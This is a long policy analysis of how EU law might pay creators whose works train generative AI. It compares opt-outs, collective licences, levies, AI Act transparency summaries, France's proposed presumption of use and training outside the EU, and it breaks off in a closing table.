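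Under the plan, providers would pay a levy because their output competes with human work, but only rights holders who let companies train on their works for free would receive any of it. If two illustrators lost the same amount of work to an image generator, the one who had opted out of training would get nothing. Excluding her makes sense if the levy is a reward for allowing training, but not if it is compensation for competition.

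Two of the plan's terms also need definitions. As Cornelißen points out, a generated advertisement plausibly competes with human work, but it is unclear whether generated code or a list of software tests does. It is also unclear whether a rights holder "releases" a work by not opting out. If so, almost everyone who has published on the open web would be entitled to a share, and the societies would have to find them. Requiring rights holders to register would make the scheme manageable, but people who have never heard of it would miss out, and they are largely the same people who never opt out today.

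### A publisher and a freelance author

This example shows how the models treat a large and a small rights holder. **All figures are invented.** A regional newspaper publisher owns the rights to 200,000 online articles, and a freelance author owns the rights to 200 articles, which she publishes on her own website. One AI company would pay €0.50 per article per year for a negotiated licence, and negotiating costs each rights holder €1,000 a year.

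Under present law, the publisher and the author both earn nothing if they do not opt out. If they opt out, the publisher sells a licence for €100,000 and keeps €99,000 after €1,000 in costs. The author's articles are worth €100 to the company, so with the same costs she would lose €900 on a licence and does not sell one.

Requiring prior permission would not change these sums. Prices might rise, since the company could no longer use free articles from elsewhere instead, but even at double the price the author would earn €200 and spend €1,000. She would gain control, because the company could no longer train on her articles just because she forgot to opt out.

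Assume that under the collective licence, the law requires permission for training and a society charges a flat €0.40 per article. Under the right to payment, the tariff is €0.20 and there is no opt-out. Under the levy, the company pays €1 million, which is shared among 10 million eligible articles. In all three cases, the society keeps 15% for its costs.

| Model | Publisher, per year | Author, per year |
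|---|---|---|
| Article 4 today, no opt-out | €0 | €0 |
| Individual licence after an opt-out | €99,000 | €0 (no deal) |
| Licence under prior permission | €99,000 | €0 (no deal) |
| Extended collective licence | €68,000 | €68 |
| Right to payment, no opt-out | €34,000 | €34 |
| Levy, shared among rights holders | €17,000 | €17 |

The tariffs are invented, so the ranking of the last three rows means nothing. A higher levy could easily pay the author more than a low collective licence. The difference between individual and collective payment depends less on the tariffs, because the author earns money only when someone else bears the cost of negotiating for her.

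The publisher, by contrast, would leave the collective licence because it earns €31,000 more on its own. Under the German version of the levy, it would opt out, sell its own licence and give up the €17,000. It would be worst off under a right to payment that belongs only to creators, because it would receive nothing. If the author had written for the newspaper and transferred her rights to it, her share of any licence fee would depend on her contract.

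Even if ten companies paid the levy, the author would receive only €170 a year. If she charges €300 for a commissioned article, losing one commission to a chatbot would cost her more than that. At rates like these, payment for training or output could supplement a freelance income but not replace it.

### The case for mandatory payment

Supporters of mandatory payment start from the industry's dependence on human work. Staats writes that generative AI is inconceivable without protected works. *Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung*, a German article on basic remuneration for AI use, adds that this dependence continues after a model's release. It argues that models produce flatter and worse results when they recombine the same old works, and that they need new human works to reflect current events and new forms of expression. If so, the industry has its own reasons to keep creators in business. The premise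 is sound, but dependence alone does not show that the industry owes creators payment, since novelists also depend on the books they have read without paying for the influence.

Supporters add that AI companies have mostly not paid. GEMA (2026) told the German parliament's culture committee that providers have so far trained on authors' works mostly without consent and without any remuneration. Maldonado, who opposes mandatory payment, partly concedes this, accepting that companies' willingness to pay for some data suggests that curated content has real value, which the mining exception lets them capture without compensation. This is one of the better pieces of evidence for the supporters because it comes from an opponent.

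The premise that AI output takes income from creators needs the most evidence. GEMA says that generated content increasingly competes directly with human work. Freelens predicts that the market for human-made works will shrink rapidly, until there is nothing left to license. It bases this forecast on what AI companies say they want to do, not on measured losses among photographers. The forecast is plausible for stock pictures and background music, where buyers often care little who made them, and less so for a novelist with loyal readers. A good test would compare incomes in fields that image generators entered early with incomes in similar fields that they entered late.

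Durantaye takes a more cautious position, which fits the evidence better, that the legislature should make sure rights holders share in the value AI creates *where* it threatens to replace their work. On this view, the developer of a music generator should probably pay. The case for payment is weaker for the developer of a program that sorts invoices, even if it was trained on the same web pages.

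Finally, supporters have to show that voluntary licences will not solve the problem. The stocktaking paper found that contracts are limited and fragmented, which supports their case, as does the example of the author whose 200 articles are worth less than the cost of a contract. This is the strongest part of the case, but it supports collective payment in particular. It does not justify giving large publishers a statutory payment on top of the licences they can sell.

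### The case against it

One of Maldonado's arguments against mandatory licensing or remuneration is that nobody has a technically feasible way to identify every rights holder in a training dataset and pay each according to how much their work contributed to the model. This is a serious problem for any scheme that promises to pay for actual contributions, but less serious for a flat tariff. Collecting societies have distributed private copying money for decades without knowing exactly who copied which song, although some people receive too much and others too little as a result.

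Of the objections to payment, cost is supported by the most figures. Bitkom points out that American developers produced 40 frontier AI models in 2024 and EU developers three, and that European companies attract 6% of global AI funding, against 61% for American companies. These gaps are real, but they opened while Article 4 was in force and mining under it was free. They show that free mining was not enough to make Europe competitive, but they are weak evidence of how much harm a payment would do.

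Biga, an economist at Krakow University of Economics, estimates in his central scenario that a mining exception with no restrictions could add €1.2 trillion to the EU's GDP by 2035. The present opt-out would keep €942 billion of this, or 79%, compared with a prior-permission regime. Letting rights holders reserve their works would forgo the remaining €258 billion. Biga compared the law in the United States, Japan, Singapore, Germany, Italy and Poland during a six-month project for the Lisbon Council, a think tank. The project was financed by Meta, which trains large models and would have to pay under most of these schemes.

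The funding is a reason to check the assumptions. The estimate assumes that a prior-permission regime would "substantially slow down" AI development, and its sums add up only if none of the €1.2 trillion would be gained under such a regime. But the two sides disagree about how much it would slow development, and collective licences could make the effect much smaller. The estimate is better read as what could be lost if prior permission goes badly than as a forecast.

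The €942 billion also does not measure the cost of a right to payment or a levy, since both let companies continue copying. Biga opposes mandatory fees at this stage, arguing that they could stifle the industry before it has mature and profitable products, and so deprive creators of future income as well. This argument gets weaker as AI companies earn more.

Opponents also warn that developers would go elsewhere. Maldonado expects them to train outside the EU and avoid European data, which would leave European languages and cultures less represented in the models. This is a good argument against fees for copying European works, but a much weaker one against a levy on services sold in the EU, because a company would pay the same levy whether or not it used Hungarian newspapers. A provider could still raise its prices or stop selling in the EU. According to Schwarzkopp, the German government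 itself warns that new rules could make foundation models more expensive or less available.

Maldonado argues that most of the money from any payment scheme would go to large collecting societies and media companies, with little for individual creators. Drexl (2025), of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, also requires that appropriate remuneration benefit authors and not the "copyright industry", some of which uses AI itself at creators' expense. But he draws the opposite conclusion from Maldonado and wants payment for every use of AI, not only where the output reproduces a work. A legislator could partly meet both concerns by reserving a fixed share for authors or making their claim non-transferable.

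The last objection is that a mandatory scheme would crowd out voluntary deals. This would happen under a right to payment without an opt-out. In the example above, no company would pay the publisher €100,000 for what it could get for a €40,000 tariff. It would happen much less under Germany's plan, which keeps the opt-out. Overall, the objections are strongest against a requirement to license everything on the web individually, and weakest against a modest levy that keeps the opt-out.

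### What the German coalition promised

Germany's position goes back to its governing parties' 2025 coalition agreement. The English version Bitkom gives says authors "must be fairly remunerated" for works that are "necessarily used" in developing generative AI. A parliamentary question published by the Bundestag lists related promises to make music streaming platforms share their revenue appropriately with creators, make the use of creative content more transparent and traceable, and help develop fair remuneration models.

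Bitkom reads the sentence on AI narrowly, arguing that the parties recognised existing law and did not call for a new payment obligation or levy. It takes "necessarily" to refer to identifiable works, and argues that no single page in a huge web dataset was necessary, only the aggregate.

The literal point about single pages is fair, but the conclusion is hard to accept. If no individual work is ever necessary, the parties promised payment to almost nobody, which would be odd in a coalition agreement. If the works were necessary as a whole, that is a reason to pay their authors collectively. Bitkom is right, however, that the sentence does not specify a levy, and voluntary licences could fulfil it if enough authors obtained them.

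Germany's current plan differs from the promise in ways that Bitkom's reading does not address. The agreement refers to authors and to works used in developing AI, while the plan would charge for what AI generates and pay rights holders, who include publishers. Authors who opt out would get nothing under the plan, which is consistent with the agreement only if companies respect the opt-outs.

### Payment together with lawful access

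Which payment schemes are compatible with continued lawful access for AI companies depends on what "access" means. If it means using works without asking each owner, a right to payment or a levy provides both appropriate payment and access. If use under a licence also counts as access, a scheme that requires prior permission can provide both too.

The table uses the first, stricter meaning. The last column lists only support that the press has attributed to signatory governments or to a group led by Germany.

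| Model | What happens to Article 4 | Payment and access together? | Reported support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual licences after an opt-out | Stays | Partly: access to works not opted out is free, so their owners are not paid | Germany, for rights holders who opt out |
| Licences under prior permission | Narrows or goes | No: companies must ask each owner | None reported |
| Extended collective licences | Can stay, but must narrow to bring in much money | Largely, if most owners stay in the scheme | None reported for the note |
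| Right to payment | Stays, but is no longer free | Yes | Thirteen states asked the Commission in December to consider it |
| Levy on services or output | Stays | Yes, though payment no longer depends on which works a company used | Germany, in its reply to the consultation |

The gap in the third row may reflect the reporting more than the governments' views. Some member states suggested sector-specific collective licences and EU-wide licensing terms in their replies to Denmark's 2025 questionnaire, but the Council of the EU's record does not name those states. A majority of the states that replied wanted immediate further action on AI and copyright, while a few urged caution.

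The December call also leaves the form of payment open, because the duty to pay that Satellifacts describes could be either a levy or a right attached to Article 4. It is also unclear whether creators would keep the opt-out. Keeping it or losing it makes a difference of €65,000 a year to the publisher in the example, and matters more than the tariff to a photographer who wants nothing to do with AI.

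## Transparency, proof and training outside the EU

An opt-out gives a rights holder something to sell only if AI companies think she could catch them copying without a licence. She usually could not, because the copies are on the developer's machines and can rarely be detected from the finished model. Her server logs may show that a known crawler fetched a page, but not whether the company trained on it, and they don't record crawlers fetching copies of her work from other websites.

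Article 6 of the EU's Directive 2004/48, on the enforcement of intellectual property rights, already allows a judge to order the other side to produce evidence it holds, subject to protection for confidential information. But the claimant must first support her claim with reasonably available evidence, which a photographer with only a suspicion does not have.

### What the AI Act makes providers publish

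Article 53 of the AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training. Under recital 107, the summary should help rights holders enforce their rights, but it should also be broad in scope rather than technically detailed, and take account of trade secrets. These aims conflict because a rights holder needs to know whether a particular work was used.

The Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. In it, a provider identifies its model and gives the approximate amount of text, images and other material it used. The provider also describes its sources, which can include public datasets, licensed collections, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data, and explains how it dealt with opt-outs and illegal content.

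The rule on scraped websites matters most to people who publish online. It requires a provider to list the top 10% of all the domain names it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies may list the top 5% or the top 1,000, whichever is fewer. Maurel (2026) quotes the rule in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles*, a report to the French National Assembly.

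If a large company scraped five million domains, it would name 500,000 of them. A photographer's website with forty pictures would almost certainly not be on the list. A big newspaper would probably find its domain there, but could not see which articles the company had copied. A small company that scraped the same five million domains would name only 1,000.

Maurel objects that the Commission gave no clear reason for choosing 10%. He also quotes a July 2025 joint declaration in which organisations of journalists, writers and film producers rejected any claim that the template provides sufficient transparency. They are right that the template does not let most creators check for their own works, but the list can still be useful evidence. If it includes a pirate library, that raises the question of whether the works were accessed lawfully.

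One published example is the summary for Apertus, an open language model that EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. Its developers went well beyond the template. They trained only on openly available data and released their code for preparing it, so an outsider can reconstruct much of the dataset and look for a particular page. A company that regards its dataset as a competitive advantage is unlikely to do the same.

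Providers of new models have had to publish a summary since 2 August 2025, but those whose models were on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027. The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, order a provider to comply, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market.

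The *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026) from the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and an adviser on bills, notes that providers must keep technical documentation on where their data came from and how they obtained and selected it. The Commission's AI Office can ask for this documentation, but rights holders cannot.

### How a presumption of use would work

Under a presumption of use, a court assumes that an AI provider used a work until the provider shows otherwise. The provider has to explain what was in its training dataset, so the claimant no longer has to see it.

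The French parliament is considering a presumption that a provider has used a work, in the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026). The presumption would apply in civil cases as soon as an indication made that use plausible. The indication could come from how the provider developed or deployed the system, or from the system's output.

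The Conseil d'État considered a single indication enough. Its examples were a chatbot's answers, technical expert reports, scientific articles, public admissions by providers, and facts that emerge in foreign lawsuits. An author in Paris could therefore benefit from documents that an American court forced a company to disclose. Maurel would also count memorised passages and proof that a company used pirate libraries. He cites American proceedings over the millions of pirated books that Anthropic used to train its model Claude.

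Suppose a novelist has published a short story only on her website, where she has validly opted out of text and data mining. A chatbot with its web search switched off can name the story's characters and describe its ending. Under the French bill, she would show these answers to the judge. If the judge found it plausible that the chatbot's provider had used the story, the provider would have to prove that it had not. It could produce its own records or ask the court to appoint an expert to search the training data.

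If the provider failed to rebut the presumption, the novelist would have proved use but would not yet have won. The Conseil d'État stresses that the bill presumes use, not infringement. The judge would still have to decide whether the use involved a reproduction, whether Article 4 covers it, whether the provider had lawful access and whether the opt-out was valid. If the novelist had never opted out, the provider could still win the case.

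This limit is also why France can probably adopt the rule alone. Member states generally set their own rules of evidence, even for rights that come from EU law, and the Conseil d'État concluded that the bill only set a rule of evidence. It suggested replacing the word "exploited" with "used", because "exploited" in French law overlaps with the reproduction right, which only EU legislators may define.

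### The French bill and the European Parliament's version

Senator Laure Darcos and five colleagues introduced the bill in December 2025. National talks between rights holders and AI providers had failed to produce an agreement, according to the Sénat's *Présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d'IA*. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in April 2026, and the National Assembly's culture committee approved the same text by early June.

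The Darcos bill then stalled in the National Assembly. On 10 June, the performers' collecting society Adami complained in *IA : qui veut empêcher la protection des artistes ?* (2026) that the president's party had tabled more than 100 amendments to the single-article bill. The Socialist group put the bill back on the agenda for 19 November, a day when the group could choose the Assembly's business. A committee adopted a compromise amendment on 18 November, Satellifacts' *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos* (2026) reports. The far-right National Rally responded with a series of further amendments, according to Burnod's *PPL Darcos* (2026). The deputies ran out of time before they reached the bill, Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026) reports. If the Assembly eventually passes a different text, the bill will have to go back to the Senate.

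The next day, France supported the German request in Brussels. Its support for the note is therefore weak evidence of its position on a presumption. Deputies from the president's party had helped to delay the French bill.

The European Parliament called for a different kind of presumption in its resolution of March 2026. In the passage Maurel quotes, a court would, under certain conditions, presume that a provider had used a work if the provider had not been fully transparent. The provider could still prove that it had not used the work. Parliament's version covers works that a chatbot retrieves to answer a question as well as works used in training.

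The two versions give providers different incentives. Under Parliament's version, a provider could avoid the presumption by disclosing everything, while under the French bill even a transparent provider would face it if there were an indication of use. *Amendement N° AC9* (Bothorel, 2026) would have exempted providers that meet the AI Act's transparency duties, but it failed. The exemption would have been generous, since a provider can meet those duties by naming only a tenth of the domains it scraped.

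### The case for the presumption and the objections

Supporters argue that the party with the information should have to produce it. The Conseil d'État accepted that the bill would reduce an imbalance between a rights holder and the only company that knows what its dataset contains. French copyright law has similar rules for other facts that are hard to prove, such as the presumption that the person named as a work's author is its author.

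Maurel also expects the rule to encourage licensing, because a company that might have to prove it did not use a work has a reason to buy a licence before anyone sues. This is plausible where the company wants the work, but a company could also keep better records and buy nothing. Maurel presents the presumption as a second-best measure in the absence of full transparency.

Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that providers would have to prove a negative, which is impossible, and that this would penalise French AI companies. Maillard (2026), in *Amendement N° 25*, adds that French law requires companies relying on the general exception to destroy their data after mining, so they would have nothing left to search. Maurel replies that whoever chooses the training data is responsible for being able to trace it.

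His reply works well for future models, because a developer can delete the works and still keep a record of web addresses and fingerprints. It works less well for models whose developers did not expect to need such records, and the bill would apply to cases pending when it takes effect. Small companies have a further problem if they build products on someone else's model without seeing its training data. The Conseil d'État notes that they could bring the model's developer into the case, but they would still have to pay for a lawyer.

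**Trade secrets.** The contents of a dataset can be valuable to competitors. In *Amendement N° 36*, Thevenot and Genetet (2026) wanted the bill to state that the presumption could not force a provider to disclose trade secrets. The Conseil d'État thought the ordinary rules were enough, since a judge can appoint an expert under conditions that protect confidential information. The expert could search the dataset for a particular story and tell the court only whether it was there. This approach seems good, at least when the provider still has the data.

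Thevenot (2026), in *Amendement N° AC15*, objected that one indication is a very low threshold and invites abuse. She proposed requiring several serious and consistent indications. The reply is that a judge must still find use plausible, and that winning on use does not establish infringement. Maurel also points out that lawsuits are expensive for rights holders, which discourages weak claims. Expense is less of a deterrent for a collecting society, which can sue over thousands of works at once, than for a single novelist.

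Thevenot's objection is strongest where style is the only indication, because a model can learn a style from fan drawings and copyright does not protect style as such. Maurel suggests that output "in the style of" an artist could trigger the presumption, and mentions the 2025 wave of AI images imitating the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. A judge could handle such cases under the existing wording by giving style little weight, without requiring several indications in every case.

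Bothorel's *Amendement N° AC8* (2026) would have limited the presumption to works whose owners had opted out. This limit looks sensible if Article 4 covers training, but it would have excluded a novelist who never opted out and whose book a company took from a pirate library. She has a strong claim because the company lacked lawful access, and she needs help with proof as much as anyone.

Digital companies have also warned that some models could be withdrawn from France if the bill passes. Boero (2026), in *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?*, notes that they gave no examples, so the warning is hard to assess. An EU-wide presumption would make such a warning less credible, since a provider would lose far more by leaving the EU than by leaving France alone.

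### Copying outside the EU

A provider that admits using a work can still say that it copied the work outside the EU. Copyright is territorial, so each country's law governs copying within its borders. If a company downloads works and trains a model in the United States, American law determines whether it needed permission. That law includes fair use, a flexible defence with no direct equivalent in the EU. An opt-out under Article 4(3) has no effect under American law.

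Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in England. In 2025 it dropped its claim that Stability AI had infringed copyright by training an image model, because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom.

Recital 106 of the AI Act seems to close this gap. It says that any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market should have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, wherever the model was trained. The stated reason is that no provider should gain a competitive advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards than the EU's.

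The recital is better read as requiring providers to respect European opt-outs wherever they train, as a condition of selling in the EU. A provider could object that the recital is circular, because EU copyright law does not normally govern copying in Oregon and complying with it there would require nothing. But that reading would leave the recital without a purpose. The AI Act gives the Commission the power to enforce the condition, but a recital cannot make copying that is lawful in America an infringement of copyright in Germany.

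Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, treated foreign training as a question of copyright law. He considered whether EU copyright can protect against training outside the Union before he turned to reproduction and the mining exception. This order makes sense because Article 4 matters only where EU copyright applies. But he considered this part of the opinion hypothetical, so the judges may never reach the question.

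He found that applying the press publishers' right to chatbot answers is consistent with territoriality. A provider that trains abroad can therefore still face a claim in the EU over its chatbot's use of a publisher's articles there.

### A model trained in the United States and offered in Germany

Suppose an American company trains a language model in Oregon and sells access to it in Germany. The training data includes a poem that a Berlin poet published on her website with a valid opt-out.

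She probably cannot sue in Germany over the training. The company's crawler contacted a German server, but the company made its copies in Oregon. If it had cleaned the data on a server in Frankfurt, German law would apply to those copies and her opt-out would count. She cannot tell where the company made its copies. The French presumption would not solve this even if Germany adopted it, because it presumes that a provider used a work but does not establish where the use took place.

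Her position improves if the model has memorised the poem and runs on servers in Germany. Under the Munich court's reasoning in the GEMA case, the weights stored there would contain a copy of the poem. If the model runs only in Oregon, this argument is much weaker.

If the chatbot recites the poem to users in Germany, the poet can rely on German copyright wherever the company trained the model or keeps its servers. If it only writes new poems, having learned a little from hers, she has no claim over the output. This second case is the most likely, and in it she can rely only on the AI Act. The company must publish a summary of its training content, which will probably not name her small website, and must have a policy for respecting opt-outs. The Commission could fine the company for ignoring her opt-out, but she would receive nothing.

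A German start-up that trained on the same poem in Munich would infringe her copyright and face a risk of damages that its American competitor avoids. If this is what Weimer meant by "fair conditions of competition", the AI Act only partly meets his demand.

The EU could go further and make a provider liable for selling a model in the EU if training it there would have infringed copyright. The European Parliament's March resolution called for EU copyright law to apply to generative AI on the EU market wherever the training took place. Critics could object that this would punish conduct that was lawful where it happened, and that other countries might do the same to European companies. Supporters could answer that the EU already sets rules for imported toys and cars without regulating foreign factories. The comparison is reasonable, but an inspector can test a toy, whereas nobody can reliably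 tell from a finished model which works its developer copied. A foreign-training rule would therefore also need disclosure or a presumption.

A levy on AI services sold in the EU would apply wherever a company trained its model.

### What the transparency and enforcement demands would require

Hesse mentions neither a presumption of use nor a rule on foreign training in his account of the fifteen states' initiative. Weimer's call for better enforcement of existing copyright would be consistent with a presumption of use, which changes the rules of proof but not the rights themselves. It fits a foreign-training rule less well, because such a rule would create a new liability. Neither Hesse's omission nor Weimer's call is evidence that the states support or oppose these measures.

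The table shows what it would take to adopt the main options.

| Measure | Demand it would serve | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Longer lists of scraped websites | Transparency | The Commission could revise its template |
| A list of every work used | Transparency | Probably an amendment to the AI Act, which requires only a summary |
| Fines for missing summaries or inadequate opt-out policies | Transparency and enforcement | The Commission already has the power |
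| A presumption of use | Enforcement | National legislation, or an EU law for a uniform rule |
| Damages for training outside the EU | Enforcement | New EU copyright legislation |

The Commission could improve transparency considerably without a new law. For example, it could require a provider to list half of the domains it scraped, or to let rights holders search for a domain name. But even a complete list of domains would leave out individual works, so it would not help a photographer whose picture the provider copied from someone else's website.

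At least two of the signatories have asked for more than the current rules provide. According to GESAC, Spain's proposal to the culture ministers in May called for more transparency than the AI Act requires. Germany wants rights holders to be able to check whether companies respect their opt-outs. To do that, they would need to know which pages a company copied and when, which the current template does not require providers to disclose.

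## The scheduled review and the path to a new law

An EU-wide presumption of use, liability for training abroad and a right to payment would all need EU legislation, which the Commission would have to propose. The 2019 directive does not require it to do so. Article 30 requires the Commission to review the directive no sooner than 7 June 2026 and to report its main findings to Parliament, the Council and the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body. The article sets no deadline for the report. A report in 2028 concluding that the directive works well enough would satisfy Article 30.

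### A review is not a proposal

The European Commission is reviewing whether the 2019 directive made protected content easier to use online, improved licensing and made the copyright marketplace fairer, according to its *Commission seeks views for the review of EU copyright rules* (2026). Part of the evidence comes from Verian's *DSM Directive Survey*, which ran until 14 June. Verian asked commercial users whether they had relied on Article 4 and how far it met their needs, and asked authors whether they knew of cases in which someone had used their work to develop AI models. Most authors have no way of knowing, so few yes answers would be weak evidence that such use is rare.

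In an impact assessment, Commission officials define a problem, set out options (including doing nothing) and estimate who would gain and lose from each. For AI and copyright, they might compare a levy with a stricter opt-out. The Commission's rules normally call for an impact assessment before a major bill.

The fifteen states asked for a proposal, which is the draft law itself. A thorough report under Article 30 would fulfil the Commission's legal duty but would not give them that draft.

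### The Commission's own initiative

The demand goes well beyond Article 30, but much less far beyond the Commission's existing plans. On 13 May 2026, the day after the culture ministers' debate, the Commission opened a call for evidence on both the review and a "Targeted initiative for a better copyright environment for European creativity and innovation". Wolters Kluwer's *A Blind Spot at the Heart of EU Copyright and AI Policymaking?* treats this as formal confirmation that new legislation is planned. The law has a provisional title, "Directive enhancing the copyright environment for European creativity and innovation", according to Wolters Kluwer's *Europe's next copyright reform moves a step closer to reality*.

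The initiative covers AI, the piracy of live events, sound recordings by nationals of non-EU countries, and the use of protected content in research. Covering them together gives governments more concessions to trade, but a dispute over pirated football streams could delay the rules on AI.

The Commission wants better AI licensing, enforcement and pay for creators, "while making it easier for providers of generative AI to access copyright-protected content", as quoted in Open Future's *Squaring the Copyright and AI Circle* (2026). Hesse's account of the November request also combines payment for creators with access for AI providers. The measures under consideration include giving rights holders better information about how their content is used, and mediation or arbitration to help them agree licences with AI companies.

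The *Blind Spot* commentary objects that the Commission treats "use of works by AI" as one activity. A model trains on billions of works, and nobody can tell how much each contributed, so an arbitrator would have no sound basis for a price. A chatbot that retrieves an article to answer a question uses an identifiable work each time, so a price per use is feasible. The commentary therefore favours licences for retrieval and something closer to a levy for training. It warns that if the Commission merges the two now, the mistake will carry over into the impact assessment and then into the bill.

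The distinction is sound, but the argument against training licences is slightly overstated, because a record company can sell access to its whole catalogue without knowing what each song adds to the model.

AI was again one of four themes in the targeted consultation that followed in September. The European Commission's *La Commission sollicite un retour d'information sur les défis* invited national authorities to reply alongside companies and rights holders, so governments could submit their own detailed positions.

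### What the Commission has committed itself to

In the spring, the European Commission wrote its formal reply to Parliament's March resolution. In that reply, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), it promises to examine the effect of the mining exceptions and to "explore the need for adjustments" to copyright law or for additional measures. It leaves the Court of Justice to decide what counts as a valid opt-out.

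Its plans for the fifteen states' other concerns are similarly tentative. It will explore measures to help the two sides agree on licences that respect a work's market value. It will also explore ways to strengthen rights holders' position in enforcement and further ways to get them the information they need. Meanwhile, it recommends that AI providers voluntarily answer rights holders who ask about the use of their works on particular websites.

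The most concrete item is a study the Commission was finalising on an EU registry of opt-outs that would recognise works by their digital fingerprints. The Commission wants any registry to comply with the Berne Convention.

In its reply, the Commission did not propose a statutory right to payment, and its references to licences and market value suggest that it preferred negotiated deals. Satellifacts wrote in December that "Brussels" had already called for AI companies to pay creators, a description that fits Parliament much better than the Commission's reply.

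The timetable is also uncertain. Initiative Urheberrecht expected the legislative initiative in the first quarter of 2027, while *European Commission Paves the Way for a New Reform of European Copyright Law*, a notice from OPI, the Greek copyright office, reports only that the Commission expects a possible proposal during 2027. The AI strategy for the cultural and creative sectors is also expected in the first quarter of 2027, according to the eight states' May note, which the Council of the EU circulated.

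### How 432 respondents answered

The call for evidence drew 432 responses by 25 June. Paul Keller of Open Future used a language model to classify them, and he cautions that the counts show only orders of magnitude. Open Future itself filed a response in favour of a levy.

Of the 303 responses that took a position on Article 4, 105 supported keeping the exception but making opt-outs enforceable, backed by stronger transparency rules. Another 72 supported excluding generative training from the exception, so that developers would need a licence by default. Collecting societies and the audiovisual sector led this group, but the big international bodies for music and film were not part of it. Of 33 responses from the technology industry, 19 favoured leaving Article 4 unchanged and nine favoured clarifying it. Meta wanted to abolish the opt-out.

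About 151 responses, from all sides of the debate, described the present system of opt-out signals as broken. But the registry the Commission is studying is not a popular remedy. CISAC, the international confederation of authors' collecting societies, thinks a central registry would add bureaucracy to a procedure that already works badly.

Keller recommends that the Commission start with transparency, since 185 responses were in favor of making developers disclose every work they train on and only 13 were in favor of summaries. But rights holders sent 172 of the 185, and they filed more than seven times as many responses as the technology industry, so these counts overstate the agreement. Shared infrastructure, such as common databases of who owns what, is a better candidate for consensus because 155 responses were in favor and 25 were against, with supporters on both sides.

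The responses on payment give little support to the thirteen states that, as Teraz.sk reported, asked the Commission in December to consider a statutory right to remuneration. Direct licensing was the first choice of 125 respondents, another 76 wanted collecting societies to handle the licences, and 40 opposed any new payment mechanism. Only seven endorsed a statutory levy on AI providers.

The states could still be right. Large rights holders can expect to earn more from their own licences than from a tariff, and 93 of the responses came from large corporate rights holders, compared with 46 from organisations of individual creators. The French AI developer Mistral suggested a levy on commercial AI revenue to cover the initial training of models, combined with licences for later fine-tuning and for retrieval.

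### Parliament's resolution of 10 March 2026

Parliament adopted its resolution on copyright and generative AI by 460 votes to 71, according to Maldonado. Parliament asked for full enforcement of existing law, easier voluntary licensing, more transparency and fair remuneration. It also asked for an additional legal framework to clarify the licensing rules and restore rights holders' bargaining power. It paid particular attention to news publishers, who have little control over what generative AI does with their articles.

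Maldonado, who wants to keep Article 4, reads the resolution as a call to clarify the rules, not to abandon the exception. The word "additional" gives this reading some support. But Parliament's complaint that current law is insufficient, which the eight states quoted in May, is hard to reconcile with leaving the exception as it is.

The text on Article 4 became more cautious in committee. The rapporteur, Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right EPP group, had drafted a paragraph that supported clarifying the exception's "main flaws and ambiguities", particularly the lack of a clear machine-readable standard for opt-outs and the concept of lawful access. In the European Parliament's *Compromise amendment proposals* (2026), dated 19 January, the paragraph instead begins by noting the ambiguities. Voss proposed that the compromises replace all the individual amendments, leaving none for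 a separate vote.

One plausible reason for the change is that clarification can help either side. A member who wants generative training taken out of Article 4 would hesitate to support a clearer opt-out, because having an opt-out implies that the exception covers training.

Parliament's vote could not by itself deliver the fix described in the headline of Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for 'permanent' fix for AI copyright* (2026). Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, Parliament can formally request a proposal from the Commission by a majority of all its members, which is 361 of 720. The 460 votes in favour would have been enough, but Parliament adopted an ordinary non-legislative resolution instead. The Commission still had to reply, but only a request under Article 225 would have required it to explain why it was not submitting a proposal.

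### Guidance, an amendment, a new law or a judgment

The Commission could act fastest through guidance. It could publish its own reading of Article 4, finish the list of opt-out signals or revise the template for training summaries, all within months. But courts could disagree with its reading of copyright law, and guidance cannot require anyone to pay for a use that the law allows for free.

Legislation takes much longer. The Commission proposed the 2019 directive on 14 September 2016, and the Council approved it two years and seven months later, on 15 April 2019. Member states had until 7 June 2021 to write it into national law, almost four years and nine months after the proposal. Most missed that deadline, Poland by more than three years.

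At the same pace, a directive proposed at the end of March 2027 would pass around the end of October 2029 and reach national law in December 2031. If the Commission waited until the end of 2027 to propose it, the deadline for national law would fall in September 2032. The models that companies are training now would probably be long out of use by then.

The pace could be different this time. The next European Parliament elections are due in June 2029, and negotiators often hurry to finish before an election, as they did in 2019. If they fail, the new Parliament has to take up the proposal. The EU could also avoid the two years for national legislation by adopting a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, but the provisional title indicates that the Commission has a directive in mind.

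Legislators could amend Article 4 by excluding generative AI training, specifying what counts as a valid opt-out or requiring payment. Open Future warns that changing the scope of text and data mining would also affect researchers, because the research exception uses the same term. That is a good reason not to rewrite the shared definition in Article 2(2), but a weaker objection to an exclusion that applies only to Article 4.

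According to the *Blind Spot* commentary, the Commission does not currently expect to reopen the 2019 directive and plans to put the AI measures in a separate law. Leaving the directive unchanged would not necessarily protect the exception. The new law could require generative AI companies to pay for the copying that Article 4 permits, or exclude them from the exception through a more specific rule.

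The EU could also wait for the Court of Justice. The Court may rule in *Like Company* by about May 2027, but it may not reach the questions on training. A later case could take another two years or so after a national court refers it. The Court can interpret Article 4, but it cannot design a levy or set up a registry. Its interpretations normally apply to the past as well, so a ruling that Article 4 never covered generative training would expose companies to claims over models they have already built, whereas new legislation would mostly govern future conduct.

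| Instrument | What it could deliver | How soon | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission guidance | A list of opt-out signals, fuller training summaries, an official reading of Article 4 | Months | Does not bind courts on copyright |
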